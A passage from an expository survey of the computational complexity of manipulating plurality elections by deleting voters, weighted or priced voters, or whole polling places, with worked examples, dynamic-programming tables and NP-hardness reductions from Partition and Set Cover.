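where C(s_i, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the i-th rival's s_i supporters, and d runs over the values that leave this rival with at most j − 1 votes. Multiplying by the number of ways to leave p with j votes, and summing over j, gives the total. This takes polynomial time because every voter supports exactly one candidate, so the choices for different rivals affect each other only through the number of deletions. Wojtas and colleagues wrote their recursion for added voters and obtained the count for deletions by subtraction. Deleting at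 most k of n voters leaves at least n − k, so they count all the electorates in which p wins and subtract those with fewer than n − k voters.

Deleting voters at random is far less likely to change the winner than deleting chosen voters. In Florida in 2000, deleting 538 Bush voters would have put Gore ahead, but deleting 538 random voters would almost certainly have left Bush ahead. If every voter had independently stayed at home with probability 1%, about 60,000 people would have been missing, and Gore would have had roughly a 1.3% chance of finishing ahead of Bush. Gore's chance rises to 25% if each voter stays at home with probability 10%, and to 41% if that probability is 50%.

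Some people are more likely to vote than others, and Imber and Kimelfeld (2021), in *Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters*, allow each voter a separate probability of turning up. Under plurality the candidates' scores are then independent of one another, because no voter affects two of them. The probability that c wins, alone or tied, is therefore

Σ Pr(c gets s votes) × Π Pr(r gets at most s votes),

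where the sum runs over all scores s and the product over all rivals r. To find the distribution of one candidate's score, a computer adds that candidate's supporters one by one. After supporter t, who votes with probability p_t, the probability of y votes is p_t times the previous probability of y − 1 votes, plus 1 − p_t times the previous probability of y votes.

This independence disappears once voters can support two candidates each. Imber and Kimelfeld showed this with a network in which every node is a candidate and every link is a voter who approves the two nodes it joins. Each of these voters turns up with probability one half, and a further candidate, c, has exactly one certain vote. Then c wins or ties exactly when no node receives two votes, meaning that no two of the links present share a node. Such a set of links is called a matching, so a method for calculating c's chance of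 winning or tying could also be used to count the network's matchings. Counting matchings is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting the successful deletion sets can therefore be hard even though, under this two-approval rule, a computer can find the smallest one in polynomial time.

A forecaster who accepts a small error can simulate the turnout many times and recount the votes each time, instead of doing the exact count. With 10,000 simulations, the estimate of any candidate's probability of winning has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. This method works for every voting rule whose winners are easy to compute, but it cannot reliably distinguish a tiny probability from zero.

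### Deciding on each voter as they arrive

Sometimes the attacker has to decide whether to delete a vote before later votes arrive. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2012), in *The Complexity of Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections*, describe a faculty meeting at which members hand their paper ballots to a dishonest dean one after another. The dean reads each ballot and can pocket a limited number instead of counting them, but can't remove a ballot once it has been counted.

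In this model, the chair knows the ballots cast so far, the current ballot, the number of voters still to come and how many deletions remain. The chair also ranks the candidates and sets a candidate d as the least preferred acceptable winner. The chair succeeds if d, or a candidate the chair ranks higher, finishes first or ties for first. The computational question is whether the chair can make a choice now that guarantees success whatever the later voters do, provided the chair also chooses well from then on.

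For plurality, the following method answers the question in polynomial time:

1. If no deletions remain, count the current ballot.
2. Otherwise delete it only if it names a disliked candidate who has at least as many votes as any other disliked candidate.
3. Assume that all later voters support the leading disliked candidate, and that the chair deletes as many of their ballots as the limit allows. Success is guaranteed exactly when an acceptable candidate still wins or ties.

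After the decision on the current ballot, let G be the highest score among the acceptable candidates and H the highest among the disliked ones. If f voters are still to come and r deletions remain, the test in step 3 is

G ≥ H + max(0, f − r).

Later voters cannot make the outcome worse for the chair than this. The chair can delete any ballot that would raise the highest score among the disliked candidates, so that score cannot rise until all r deletions have been used. By then, at most f − r voters are left.

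Suppose the dean wants p to win, and the count so far is six votes for p, four for a and three for b. The next ballot is for a, the dean can remove two more ballots, and three voters are still to come. The dean removes this ballot. Even if the last three voters all choose a, the dean can remove one of their ballots, and a ties p at six votes. With four voters still to come, a could reach seven, so the dean would have no guarantee. But p could still win, because some of those four might well vote for p.

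Under this definition, guaranteeing success can require many deletions. Before the first ballot, G and H are both zero, so the chair can guarantee success only with permission to delete every voter. By contrast, a chair who could see all 10,000 votes in the coin-flip election would need about 40 deletions on average. Hemaspaandra and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a chair who prepares for the worst may often be powerless, and suggest that future work try other models.

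Under other rules, planning for unknown votes can make the chair's problem much harder. For every rule whose winners are easy to compute, the online problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes all of NP. Hemaspaandra and colleagues constructed a rule for which online deletion is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem in that class, even with only two candidates. Under their rule, one candidate's name is interpreted as a logical formula. The chair's deletions set half of the formula's variables to true or false, the later ballots set the other half, and both candidates win if the formula is true. The chair therefore needs a first move that works for every reply, then a second move that works for every further reply, and so on.

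If the chair can delete at most a constant number k of voters, the online problem is in coNP, the class in which every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. For some rules it is coNP-complete even when k is zero, because the chair must know whether every possible sequence of later votes leads to success. When all the votes are known, the same limit makes the problem easy for any rule whose winners are easy to compute, since a computer can try every set of at most k of the n voters in about nᵏ steps. These hardness proofs use artificial rules, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues left open whether online control is PSPACE-complete for any natural rule.

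## Votes with weights, voters with prices, and seats won by district

The plurality formula treats all voters alike, but at a shareholders' meeting some people cast far more votes than others (weights), and an attacker may find some voters harder to keep away than others (prices). The deletion problem can still be solved in polynomial time when voters differ only in weight or only in price, but it is NP-complete when they differ in both.

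Rival r has to lose d_r votes, where d_r is that rival's term in the plurality formula. The attacker can delete any d_r of the rival's supporters if all voters are alike, but has to choose which ones to delete if they differ.

### Voters with different weights

A voter of weight w counts as w ordinary voters who all name the same candidate. In *Weighted Electoral Control*, Faliszewski and colleagues mention shareholder votes weighted by shares held, and a Swedish system from 1866 that gave the richest rural residents up to 5,000 votes each. Under the Swedish system, three people could decide the result in a tenth of the districts. Weights also arise when people vote in blocs. For example, if each research area in a university department votes as one, a chair who schedules a meeting during one area's main conference deletes a single voter, whose weight is the number of people in that area.

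In their model, the attacker can delete only a limited number of voters, whatever their weights, so the attacker should delete each rival's heaviest supporters first, until the rival has lost at least d_r votes. No other choice needs fewer deletions, because no j supporters of a rival weigh more than the j heaviest.

Suppose the 135 votes in the earlier example belong to shareholders. Candidate p still has 30 votes and c has 20, and a few large shareholders cast the votes for a and b.

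| Rival | Holdings | Votes to lose | Deletions, heaviest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12, 9, 8, 6, 5, 5 | 16 | 2 (the holdings of 12 and 9) |
| b | 20, 10, 10 | 11 | 1 (the holding of 20) |

Three deletions make p the sole winner, compared with 27 when every voter has one vote.

Faliszewski and colleagues proved a more general result for rules under which each voter supports a fixed number of candidates. Their algorithm groups voters who support the same candidates and tries every way of dividing the deletions among the groups. It is fast only if there are few candidates. Under plurality, the attacker can deal with each rival separately, so the algorithm doesn't have to try different divisions. *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (Lin, 2010) therefore lists weighted deletion under plurality as in P for any number of candidates.

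Stopping the leader is just as easy. The attacker deletes the leader's supporters, heaviest first, until the runner-up has at least as many votes. Here, deleting the shareholder with 12 votes is enough to eliminate a's five-vote lead over b.

A limit on the number of voters suits an attacker who must phone each shareholder once, however many shares that person owns. Faliszewski and colleagues concede that a real attacker might spend more effort on the largest shareholders. If the limit applied to total weight instead, deleting the heaviest voters first would no longer be optimal, because it removes 21 of a's votes, while deleting the holdings of 6, 5 and 5 removes exactly the required 16. Limiting total weight is the same as giving each voter a price equal to their weight, and the problem is then NP-complete.

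### Voters with different prices

In *The complexity of priced control in elections*, Miąsko and Faliszewski (2015) give each voter a price and the attacker a budget. They have political campaigns in mind, where a leaflet may influence one voter while another needs a ride to the polls. If all votes have equal weight, the attacker should delete the d_r cheapest supporters of each rival. To stop the leader, the attacker deletes the leader's cheapest supporters until the runner-up draws level.

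Their algorithm also allows the attacker to spend part of the budget on adding supporters of p. Each step narrows p's gap to the strongest rival by one vote, in whichever of two ways costs less:

- add the cheapest available supporter of p, or
- delete the cheapest remaining supporter of every rival who currently shares the lead.

Neither kind of step gets cheaper as the algorithm proceeds, because the attacker uses the cheapest voters first and more rivals come to share the lead. Choosing the cheaper step each time therefore gives the lowest total cost.

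Suppose that each voter in the 135-voter example has one vote, deleting a voter costs 2, and adding a supporter of p costs 3. The attacker first deletes five of a's supporters for 10, which leaves a and b tied at 40 votes. Narrowing p's gap by one more vote would then cost 4 by deletion, because a and b must each lose a supporter, but only 3 by addition. The attacker therefore adds eleven supporters of p for 33. The total is 43, compared with 54 for deleting alone and 48 for adding alone.

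Miąsko and Faliszewski found that under plurality, approval voting, Condorcet voting and Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins, every easy problem of adding or deleting voters or candidates stays easy when prices are added. They also constructed a scoring rule, with enormous point values, under which prices make the otherwise easy problem of destructive deletion NP-hard. By contrast, Faliszewski and colleagues proved that destructive deletion of weighted voters is easy for every scoring rule.

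Miąsko and Faliszewski suggest that the difference may come from the size of the limit. The limit on deletions never needs to exceed the number of voters listed in the input, but a budget written in binary can be exponentially larger than the input. Other problems become harder with weights than with prices. Under a rule where each voter supports two candidates, *Using Weighted Matching to Solve 2-Approval/Veto Control and Bribery* (2023) shows that replacing voters stays in P when they have prices, and notes that deleting weighted voters is NP-complete.

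### Weights and prices together

When voters differ in both respects, the attacker wants supporters who are heavy and cheap, and has to trade one quality against the other.

| | Equal prices | Different prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal weights** | Delete any d_r supporters of each rival | Delete the cheapest first |
| **Different weights** | Delete the heaviest first | Solve a knapsack problem for each rival |

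Let w_v be the weight of voter v and π_v the price. For each rival r, the attacker has to find a set D of r's supporters that minimises

Σ π_v, subject to Σ w_v ≥ d_r,

where both sums run over the voters in D. This is the minimum knapsack problem. (The ordinary knapsack problem asks for the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, while the minimum version asks for the cheapest items that reach a required weight.) Each voter supports only one candidate, so the attacker can solve the problem separately for each rival and add up the costs.

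Suppose a rival must lose 10 votes and has four supporters, whose weights and prices are (6, 5), (5, 4), (5, 4) and (4, 1).

| Method | Voters deleted | Weight | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest first | (6, 5), (5, 4) | 11 | 9 |
| Cheapest first | (4, 1), (5, 4), (5, 4) | 14 | 9 |
| Lowest price per vote first | (4, 1), (5, 4), (5, 4) | 14 | 9 |
| Optimum | (6, 5), (4, 1) | 10 | 6 |

After deleting the cheapest voter, the attacker needs six more votes. A voter of weight 5 has the better price per vote, but deleting that voter leaves the attacker one vote short, so the attacker has to pay to delete another. Deleting the voter of weight 4 then turns out to be unnecessary, and undoing it would reduce the total price from 9 to 8, which is still above the optimum.

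If the attacker could delete a fraction of a voter for the same fraction of the price, taking the lowest price per vote first would be optimal. The attacker would delete the voter of weight 4, one of the two voters of weight 5, and a fifth of the other, for a total of 1 + 4 + 0.8 = 5.8. Deleting whole voters can't cost less than this, and the prices are whole numbers, so the minimum is 6.

The error can be far larger. If the rival must lose 10 votes and has supporters with (weight, price) pairs (9, 1), (100, 100) and (1, 2), deleting voters in order of lowest price per vote costs 101, but deleting the first and last voters costs only 3.

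### Why the combination is NP-hard

In *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, Faliszewski and colleagues proved that bribery under plurality follows the same pattern: it is in P if voters have only weights or only prices, but NP-complete if they have both, even with two candidates. They reduced from Partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums. With one extra voter, their proof also works for deletion.

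Let the numbers in the list add up to 2S. For each number, the election has one supporter of the rival whose weight and price both equal that number. It also has one supporter of p with weight S, and the attacker has a budget of S.

The rival starts with 2S votes and must lose at least S for p to tie for first place. Each vote costs 1 to remove, and the attacker can afford to remove at most S. The attack therefore succeeds only if some of the rival's supporters have a total weight of exactly S, and those supporters form one half of the partition. For example, if the weights are 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, the rival has 32 votes and p has 16, and the attacker can delete the voters of weight 6 and 10. If p must win alone, p's supporter gets weight S + 1 and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

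A fast algorithm for the attacker's problem would thus solve Partition. The problem is also in NP, so it is NP-complete. With two candidates, making p at least tie for first is the same as stopping the rival from winning alone, so destructive control is NP-complete too.

An election with few candidates is no easier in this respect. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints*, studied covering problems, in which one buys sets until they contain every element often enough. In their translation, each rival is an element to cover d_r times, and each voter is a set that the attacker can buy. They proved that the problem is NP-complete for a single element if the sets have prices and can contain it several times, which corresponds to one rival whose supporters have both prices and weights. With only weights or only prices, they found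 algorithms for approval voting that are fixed-parameter tractable for the number of candidates. (Readers of both literatures should beware that "weight" in a covering problem means what voting researchers call a price.)

### Solving the knapsack problem

The hardness proof depends on large numbers. When the weights are small, a computer can find the cheapest deletions by filling in a table, a method known as dynamic programming. Let F(i, t) be the lowest price at which the attacker can remove at least t votes by deleting some of the rival's first i supporters. Then

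F(i, t) = min { F(i − 1, t), F(i − 1, max(0, t − w_i)) + π_i }.

The first option keeps supporter i, and the second deletes them. The table starts with F(0, 0) = 0 and F(0, t) = ∞ for every t > 0. These are some of its columns for the rival with four supporters.

| Supporters considered | 4 votes | 5 votes | 6 votes | 9 votes | 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| and (5, 4) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
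| and (5, 4) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| and (4, 1) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The last entry is 6, the smaller of two prices. Deleting only the other supporters has a price of 8. Deleting the final supporter, who has weight 4, has a price of 1, and removing six votes from the others adds 5.

The table has about d_r entries for each of the rival's supporters. With 1,000 supporters and a million votes to remove, filling it takes about a billion simple steps, which a computer can do in seconds. If the weights have twelve digits, the table may have 10¹⁵ entries. The running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in their number of digits, so this method doesn't contradict the NP-hardness proof.

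If the weights are large and the prices small, the table can instead record the greatest weight that each budget can remove. Miąsko and Faliszewski use both kinds of table for scoring rules, replacing each voter's weight with the voter's effect on the gap between two candidates. Bribery needs a more complex table because each bribed vote also raises p's score.

Large weights are also manageable if there are only a few different ones, as in a council whose members each have one, two or three votes. For each weight w, let z_w be the number of the rival's supporters with that weight whom the attacker deletes. The attacker deletes the cheapest of them first, so each further deletion costs at least as much as the one before. Bredereck and colleagues developed a general method for problems with whole-number variables and costs that rise in this way. It is fixed-parameter tractable for the number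 of variables, which here is the number of different weights.

An attacker who accepts a slightly higher price can avoid the difficulty altogether. For every ε > 0, an approximation scheme finds a set that costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum, in time polynomial in the input length and 1/ε. Faliszewski and colleagues report that Faliszewski found such a scheme for bribery in 2008. For deletion, the standard method for knapsack problems is enough. If a rival has n supporters, it works like this:

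1. Delete every supporter whose price is zero.
2. Guess the highest price P that the attacker pays in the cheapest solution, by trying every supporter's price in turn. Ignore any supporter who costs more.
3. Divide each remaining price by εP/n and round down.
4. Use the table for small prices to solve the rounded problem exactly.
5. After trying every P, keep the set with the lowest actual price.

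When the guess is right, the rounding error is less than εP/n for each voter, and so less than εP in total. The cheapest solution includes a voter who costs P, so the total error is less than ε times the minimum cost. Each rival's cost is therefore within a factor of 1 + ε of its minimum, and so is the total across rivals. With 100 supporters and ε = 0.1, no rounded price is above 1,000, however many digits the original prices have.

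### Winning a majority of districts

A similar problem arises when districts elect a parliament or a president and plurality decides each district. In the United States, all but two states give all their presidential electors to the candidate with the most votes statewide. Faliszewski and colleagues use the Electoral College as an example of a weighted election in which the states are the voters. An attacker who deletes individual people must choose which states to win and how many voters to remove in each. The following calculation is derived from the plurality formula and is not a published theorem.

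Let k_j be the deletion cost of district j, which is zero if p already wins there, and let e_j be its number of seats or electors. To reach a majority of M seats, the attacker chooses a set J of districts that minimises

Σ k_j, subject to Σ e_j ≥ M,

where both sums run over the districts in J. This is again a minimum knapsack problem, with seats as weights and deletion costs as prices. Deleting some voters in a district without winning it would be a waste.

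If every district has one seat, the attacker should win the cheapest districts first.

| District | Votes for p | Votes for the rival | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 480 | 0 |
| 2 | 495 | 505 | 11 |
| 3 | 490 | 510 | 21 |
| 4 | 300 | 700 | 401 |
| 5 | 300 | 700 | 401 |

Party p needs two more seats for a majority, and 11 + 21 = 32 deletions are enough. In a single nationwide vote, p would have 2,105 votes to the rival's 2,895 and would need 791 deletions.

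Districts can also increase the number of voters who must be deleted. In 2000, Al Gore received more votes nationwide than George W. Bush, so he would have won a national plurality vote without any deletions. Bush became president by winning Florida's 25 electors. Florida was the closest of the states that Bush won, so the smallest deletion that would have made Gore president was 538 Bush voters there.

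When districts have different numbers of seats, starting with those that need the fewest deletions can fail, just as starting with the cheapest voters can. Suppose p needs ten more electors and could win districts with 6, 5, 5 and 4 electors by deleting 5,000, 4,000, 4,000 and 1,000 voters respectively. Starting with the fewest deletions wins the districts with 4, 5 and 5 electors, for 9,000 deletions. The best choice is the districts with 6 and 4 electors, for 6,000 deletions.

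For realistic numbers of seats, the calculation is easy. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 US electors, so a table for the fifty states and Washington, DC has at most 51 × 270 = 13,770 entries. (Maine and Nebraska need separate treatment, because they award some electors by congressional district and the others statewide, so deleting one voter can affect both.)

Even with enormous numbers of electors, the problem is in P if the input lists every ballot. The attacker can delete at most n voters, so an algorithm can record the most electors p can win with each number of deletions. The problem becomes NP-complete only if the input gives vote totals in binary and the numbers of electors can be just as large. A reduction from Partition creates, for each number s, a district with s electors where the rival has s votes and p has one. Winning that district takes s deletions. The reduction also adds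 a one-elector district that p already wins. If the numbers add up to 2S, p needs S more electors for a majority and can win them with S deletions only if the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

An attacker who only wants to deny the leading party a majority can let any other party win the seats. In a district with several strong candidates, this can take far fewer deletions than making a particular party win. If the 135 voters of the earlier example formed a district, with one vote each, making p the sole winner would take 27 deletions, but six would be enough to take the seat from a.

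The calculation is more complicated if the party with the most seats wins even without a majority. Giving a rival's seat to a third party then helps p, although p gains no seat, so the table must record how many seats each party has. The table's size is still polynomial in the number of seats if the number of parties is fixed. These methods all assume that the attacker can choose individual voters within a district, but an attacker who closes a whole polling place cannot.

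## Deleting whole polling places or other separate groups

An attacker who burns a ballot box or disables a voting machine removes everyone who voted there, including supporters of the candidate the attacker wants to help. Researchers model this by putting each voter in exactly one group and requiring the attacker to delete whole groups. Stopping the leader from winning is still computationally easy, but making a chosen candidate win becomes NP-hard.

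Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014), in *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition*, give each voter a colour, and voters of the same colour stay or leave together. A colour might stand for an apartment building or a city block. They stress that members of a group may support different candidates, so a group is not the same as a single voter with a large weight.

The model suits destroyed ballots better than a closure announced in advance, because some voters would respond to the closure by going to another polling place. *Selecting Voting Locations for Fun and Profit* (2020) studies that situation, examining whether an organiser can make a chosen candidate win by deciding where to put the polling places, if people are less likely to vote when they have to travel far.

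### Counting voters or counting groups

Suppose the 135 voters of the earlier example voted at five polling places.

| Polling place | a | b | p | c | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 22 | 21 | 5 | 6 | 54 |
| Library | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Town hall | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Gym | 4 | 3 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| Museum | 2 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 25 |
| Total | 45 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 135 |

An attacker who can pick individual voters makes p the sole winner with 27 deletions. An attacker who has to remove whole polling places can do it in two ways:

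- Removing the school leaves p with 25 votes, a with 23, b with 19 and c with 14. This takes one group and 54 voters.
- Removing the library and the town hall leaves p with 30 votes, a and b with 28 each, and c with 19. This takes two groups but only 30 voters.

Which attack is smaller therefore depends on whether the attacker must limit the number of voters or the number of groups removed. Erdélyi and colleagues limit the number of voters, which suits an attacker who worries that a large drop in turnout will attract attention. Yin, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal defense against election control by deleting voter groups*, limit the number of groups, which suits an attacker who needs about the same effort to disable any polling place, whatever its size. The paper's examples range from hacking a voting machine to bombing a polling station.

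Grouping can also make victory impossible. Deleting 58 individual voters can make c the sole winner, but closing polling places cannot. At the school, library and town hall together, c is two votes ahead of p, whereas p leads c by seven at the gym and by five at the museum. The attacker would therefore have to close both the gym and the museum. But a has more votes than c at each of the other three places, so c loses if any of them remains open. Closing all five leaves every candidate with zero votes, which Kellerhals and colleagues count as a shared win for everybody.

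The plurality formula fails here because removing a group may also remove some of p's votes. It may also lower several rivals' totals at once, so the attacker can't count the deletions needed for each rival separately and add them up.

### Stopping the leader

If the attacker only wants to stop a from winning alone, it is enough for one rival to catch up. Yin and colleagues therefore test the rivals one at a time. Removing a polling place reduces a's overall lead over rival d by exactly the lead that a has over d there, so the attacker should remove the places where that lead is largest. For a limit of k groups, the method is as follows:

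1. Choose a rival d, and subtract d's votes from a's votes in every group.
2. Sort the groups by this difference, largest first.
3. Remove groups from the top of the list until k are gone or the next difference is zero or negative.
4. If d now has at least as many votes as a, the attack succeeds. Otherwise restore the groups and try the next rival.

These are a's leads in the example.

| Polling place | Lead over b | Lead over p | Lead over c |
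|---|---|---|---|
| School | 1 | 17 | 16 |
| Library | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Town hall | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Gym | 1 | −9 | −2 |
| Museum | −2 | −10 | −5 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 25 |

With one closure, the attacker can reduce a's lead over b from 5 to 2 at best, and the lead over c from 25 to 9. But closing the school turns a's 15-vote lead over p into a two-vote deficit. When the attacker deletes individual voters, the runner-up is always the easiest rival to bring level with the leader. Here the runner-up, b, needs two closures to catch a, while p, in third place, needs only one. The supporters of a and b vote in much the same places, so no single closure removes many more votes from one than from the other.

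For any rival, the method finds a successful attack if one exists, because no k groups have a larger total difference than the first k on the list. With g groups and m candidates, it takes about m · g · log g steps, most of them for sorting. *Optimally Protecting Elections* presented the method in 2016, and Kellerhals and colleagues proved a similar result the following year.

Yin and colleagues' printed algorithm needs two small corrections, which the steps above include. First, it always removes exactly k groups, although their definition allows fewer. In their example, a rival trails by three votes in one group and by two in another, and leads by one in a third. Removing the first two groups puts the rival ahead, but if the attacker may remove up to three, the printed algorithm removes all three and reports that no attack exists. Second, it requires the rival to overtake the leader, although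 ties in their model go to the attacker.

If the limit applies to voters instead of groups, sorting is no longer enough. The attacker faces a knapsack problem for each rival, in which a group's size is its weight and a's lead over the rival there is its value. When the input lists every ballot, the attacker can solve this in polynomial time with a table that records the largest reduction in a's lead for each number of voters removed. In the example, the attack that removes the fewest voters deletes the library and the town hall. Erdélyi and colleagues treated only constructive control and promised the destructive case for a later version. Bui and colleagues listed an expanded version as still in preparation in August 2026.

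### Why making a chosen candidate win is NP-hard

To make p win, the attacker has to find one set of closures that works against all the rivals together. This is hard because the problem contains Set Cover, an NP-complete problem. Given some elements, a list of sets and a number k, can one choose at most k of the sets so that every element is in at least one of them? (For instance, can k suppliers provide every part that a factory needs?)

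To turn Set Cover into an election, let N be the number of sets, and assume that every element is in at least one set, since otherwise the answer is no. The candidates are p and one rival for each element. The voters form these groups:

- **One small group for each set.** It has one voter for each element of the set, and that voter supports the element's rival.
- **One large group.** It gives p N votes, and gives each rival enough votes to bring that rival's total in the whole election to N + 1.

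The attacker may remove at most k groups and wants p to win or tie for first. In this example, the sets are A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4}, C = {4, 5, 6} and D = {2, 5}, so N = 4. They give the following election, with rivals r₁ to r₆.

| Group | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | r₅ | r₆ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
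| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large group | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Every rival is one vote ahead of p, and p's votes are all in the large group.

**A cover gives an attack.** Suppose k sets cover every element. Deleting their groups removes at least one vote from each rival, so no rival has more than N votes left. Candidate p still has N, so p wins or ties for first. In the example, A and C cover all six elements, and deleting their groups leaves all seven candidates with four votes each.

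**An attack gives a cover.** Suppose removing at most k groups makes p a winner. If the large group remains, p has N votes, so each rival must have lost at least one. That vote came from a group whose set contains the rival's element, so the sets of the removed groups cover every element. If the attacker removed the large group, p has no votes and can win only if no rival has any. The attacker must then have removed all the small groups too, and their sets also cover every element.

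In the example, only A contains element 1 and only C contains element 6, so an attacker who may remove two groups must remove A and C. Removing B and D, for instance, leaves r₁ and r₆ with five votes each, still ahead of p.

A fast method for the attacker's problem would therefore solve Set Cover quickly too. The attacker's problem is also in NP, so it is NP-complete. If p must win alone, the large group gives each rival one vote fewer, so every rival starts tied with p. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

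Unlike the knapsack proofs for voters with weights and prices, this proof doesn't depend on large numbers. The example has 34 voters, and in general no candidate has more than N + 1 votes, so the problem is hard even when the input lists every ballot. It is hard because the groups overlap in which rivals they vote for. A group with one vote for each of three rivals has the same effect as a single voter who approves of all three, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues used such voters to prove that deletion is NP-hard under approval voting.

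### How the published proofs compare

Erdélyi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete when the limit is on the number of voters deleted, by reduction from Exact Cover by Three-Sets. That is the problem of deciding, given 3q elements and a collection of three-element sets, whether some q of the sets contain each element exactly once. They printed the full proof only for a related attack, in which the chair assigns whole groups to two preliminary elections, but the construction above also works for deletion if the attacker may remove at most 3q voters. Each of the 3q rivals must lose at least one vote, so the attacker must remove exactly one from each. The attacker cannot remove the large group, which has more than 3q voters, so the removed groups must form an exact cover.

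An attacker who could choose individual voters would also need 3q deletions in this election. The hard part is therefore determining whether an attacker who can only delete whole groups can do as well. In the example with six rivals, deleting groups A and C achieves this, because together they contain six voters, one supporting each rival.

Yin and colleagues cite this theorem for their own constructive problem, although the theorem limits the number of voters deleted and their problem limits the number of groups. Their claim is still correct, because an attacker who can delete at most q groups must again remove one vote from each of 3q rivals, which is possible only if the deleted groups form an exact cover.

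Kellerhals and colleagues limited the number of groups from the start. They call the groups disjoint bundles, and deleting one member removes the whole bundle from the election. Their proof starts from Dominating Set, the problem of deciding whether h points in a network can be chosen so that every other point is linked to at least one of them. Each point becomes a rival and also gets a group, which contains one vote for that point's rival and one for each neighbour's. A large group again puts every rival one vote ahead of p. This is the Set Cover construction for the special case in which each set consists of a point and its neighbours.

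### Few closures and small groups

An attacker who can remove only a few polling places could try every combination. With 1,000 places there are only 499,500 ways to remove two, but the number rises steeply with each further closure. Kellerhals and colleagues proved that constructive deletion is W[2]-hard in the number of groups removed, so it is probably not fixed-parameter tractable for that number. This follows from their reduction from Dominating Set, which is W[2]-hard in the number of points chosen, because each chosen point becomes one removed group. They also found that destructive deletion of separate groups takes time proportional to the number of candidates multiplied by the length of the input.

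The problem remains hard even if the attacker accepts a few unnecessary closures. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates Set Cover within a constant factor, a limit that Bui and colleagues use in their work on approval voting. In the reduction above, the number of groups removed equals the number of sets chosen, so the same limit applies to minimizing the number of groups removed. Kellerhals and colleagues had left open whether their deletion problem has an efficient approximation algorithm.

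Kellerhals and colleagues proved that the constructive problem is in P if no group has more than two members, as when an attacker persuades married couples to stay at home. The attacker never needs to remove a couple that includes a supporter of p, because keeping the couple gives p at least one vote and any rival at most one.

The other couples form a network. Each rival is a point, each couple is a line between the two rivals whom its members support, and a couple who agree form a loop at one point. If rival r has to lose d_r votes, the attacker needs the smallest number of lines such that at least d_r line ends meet at each point r. This is a relative of the matching problem, and polynomial-time algorithms for it exist. (A voter without a partner can be paired with an imaginary one who supports a new candidate with no other votes.)

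In the election with 135 voters, a has to lose at least 16 votes and b at least 11, for a total of 27. If enough of their supporters are married to one another, the attacker can achieve this by deleting 14 couples, eleven with one supporter of each candidate and three in which both spouses support a. Thirteen couples could not be enough because they have only 26 members.

The problem is already NP-hard when groups have at most three members. The proof again reduces from Exact Cover by Three-Sets, but splits the large group into groups of one. The attacker may remove q groups and needs to take at least 3q votes from the rivals. Since no group has more than three voters, every removed group must be one of the triples, and no two of them may take votes from the same rival.

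### Few candidates

The hardness proofs for elections with small vote totals use many candidates. With two candidates, making p win is the same as stopping the opponent, so the sorting method solves both problems. For any other fixed number of candidates, dynamic programming gives the answer in polynomial time, as long as the input lists every ballot.

For each group i, let v_i be the list of p's leads over the rivals. In the example, the leads over a, b and c are as follows.

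| Polling place | v_i |
|---|---|
| School | (−17, −16, −1) |
| Library | (−9, −6, 0) |
| Town hall | (−8, −6, −1) |
| Gym | (9, 10, 7) |
| Museum | (10, 8, 5) |

The attacker has to choose which groups to *keep* so that every entry in the sum of their lists is at least 1, or at least 0 if a shared win is enough. Let F(i, x) be the smallest number of the first i groups that the attacker must remove so that the remaining ones give p the total leads x. Then

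F(i, x) = min { F(i − 1, x − v_i), F(i − 1, x) + 1 }.

The first option keeps group i, and the second removes it. The table starts with F(0, 0) = 0, where the second zero stands for a list of zeros, and with F(0, x) = ∞ for every other x. After the school and the library, it has four finite entries:

- (−26, −22, −1) with no removals.
- (−17, −16, −1) with one removal, the library.
- (−9, −6, 0) with one removal, the school.
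- (0, 0, 0) with two removals.

After the computer has processed all five places, the entry for (2, 6, 11) is 1, for removing the school, and the entry for (2, 2, 11) is 2, for removing the library and the town hall. To minimise the number of voters deleted rather than the number of groups, the computer adds the size of group i instead of 1.

The table saves work because different selections of groups often produce the same leads, and the computer keeps only the one that deletes less. No lead can be above n or below −n, so with m candidates there are at most (2n + 1)^(m−1) possible lists of leads. With 1,000 voters, three candidates and 50 polling places, that is about four million lists for each place, or 200 million steps, compared with about 10¹⁵ steps to try every combination of places. With only five places there are 32 combinations, so a table is unnecessary. The number of possible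 lists grows exponentially with the number of candidates, reaching about 5 × 10²⁹ for ten candidates and 1,000 voters.

The method also becomes slow when the vote totals are very large. If the input gives each group's totals in binary, the constructive problem is NP-complete with only three candidates. A short reduction from Partition proves this. Let the numbers in the Partition instance add up to 2S, and call the other two candidates r and s. For each number x, one polling place gives 2x votes to r and x votes to p. One further place gives S votes to p and 2S to s.

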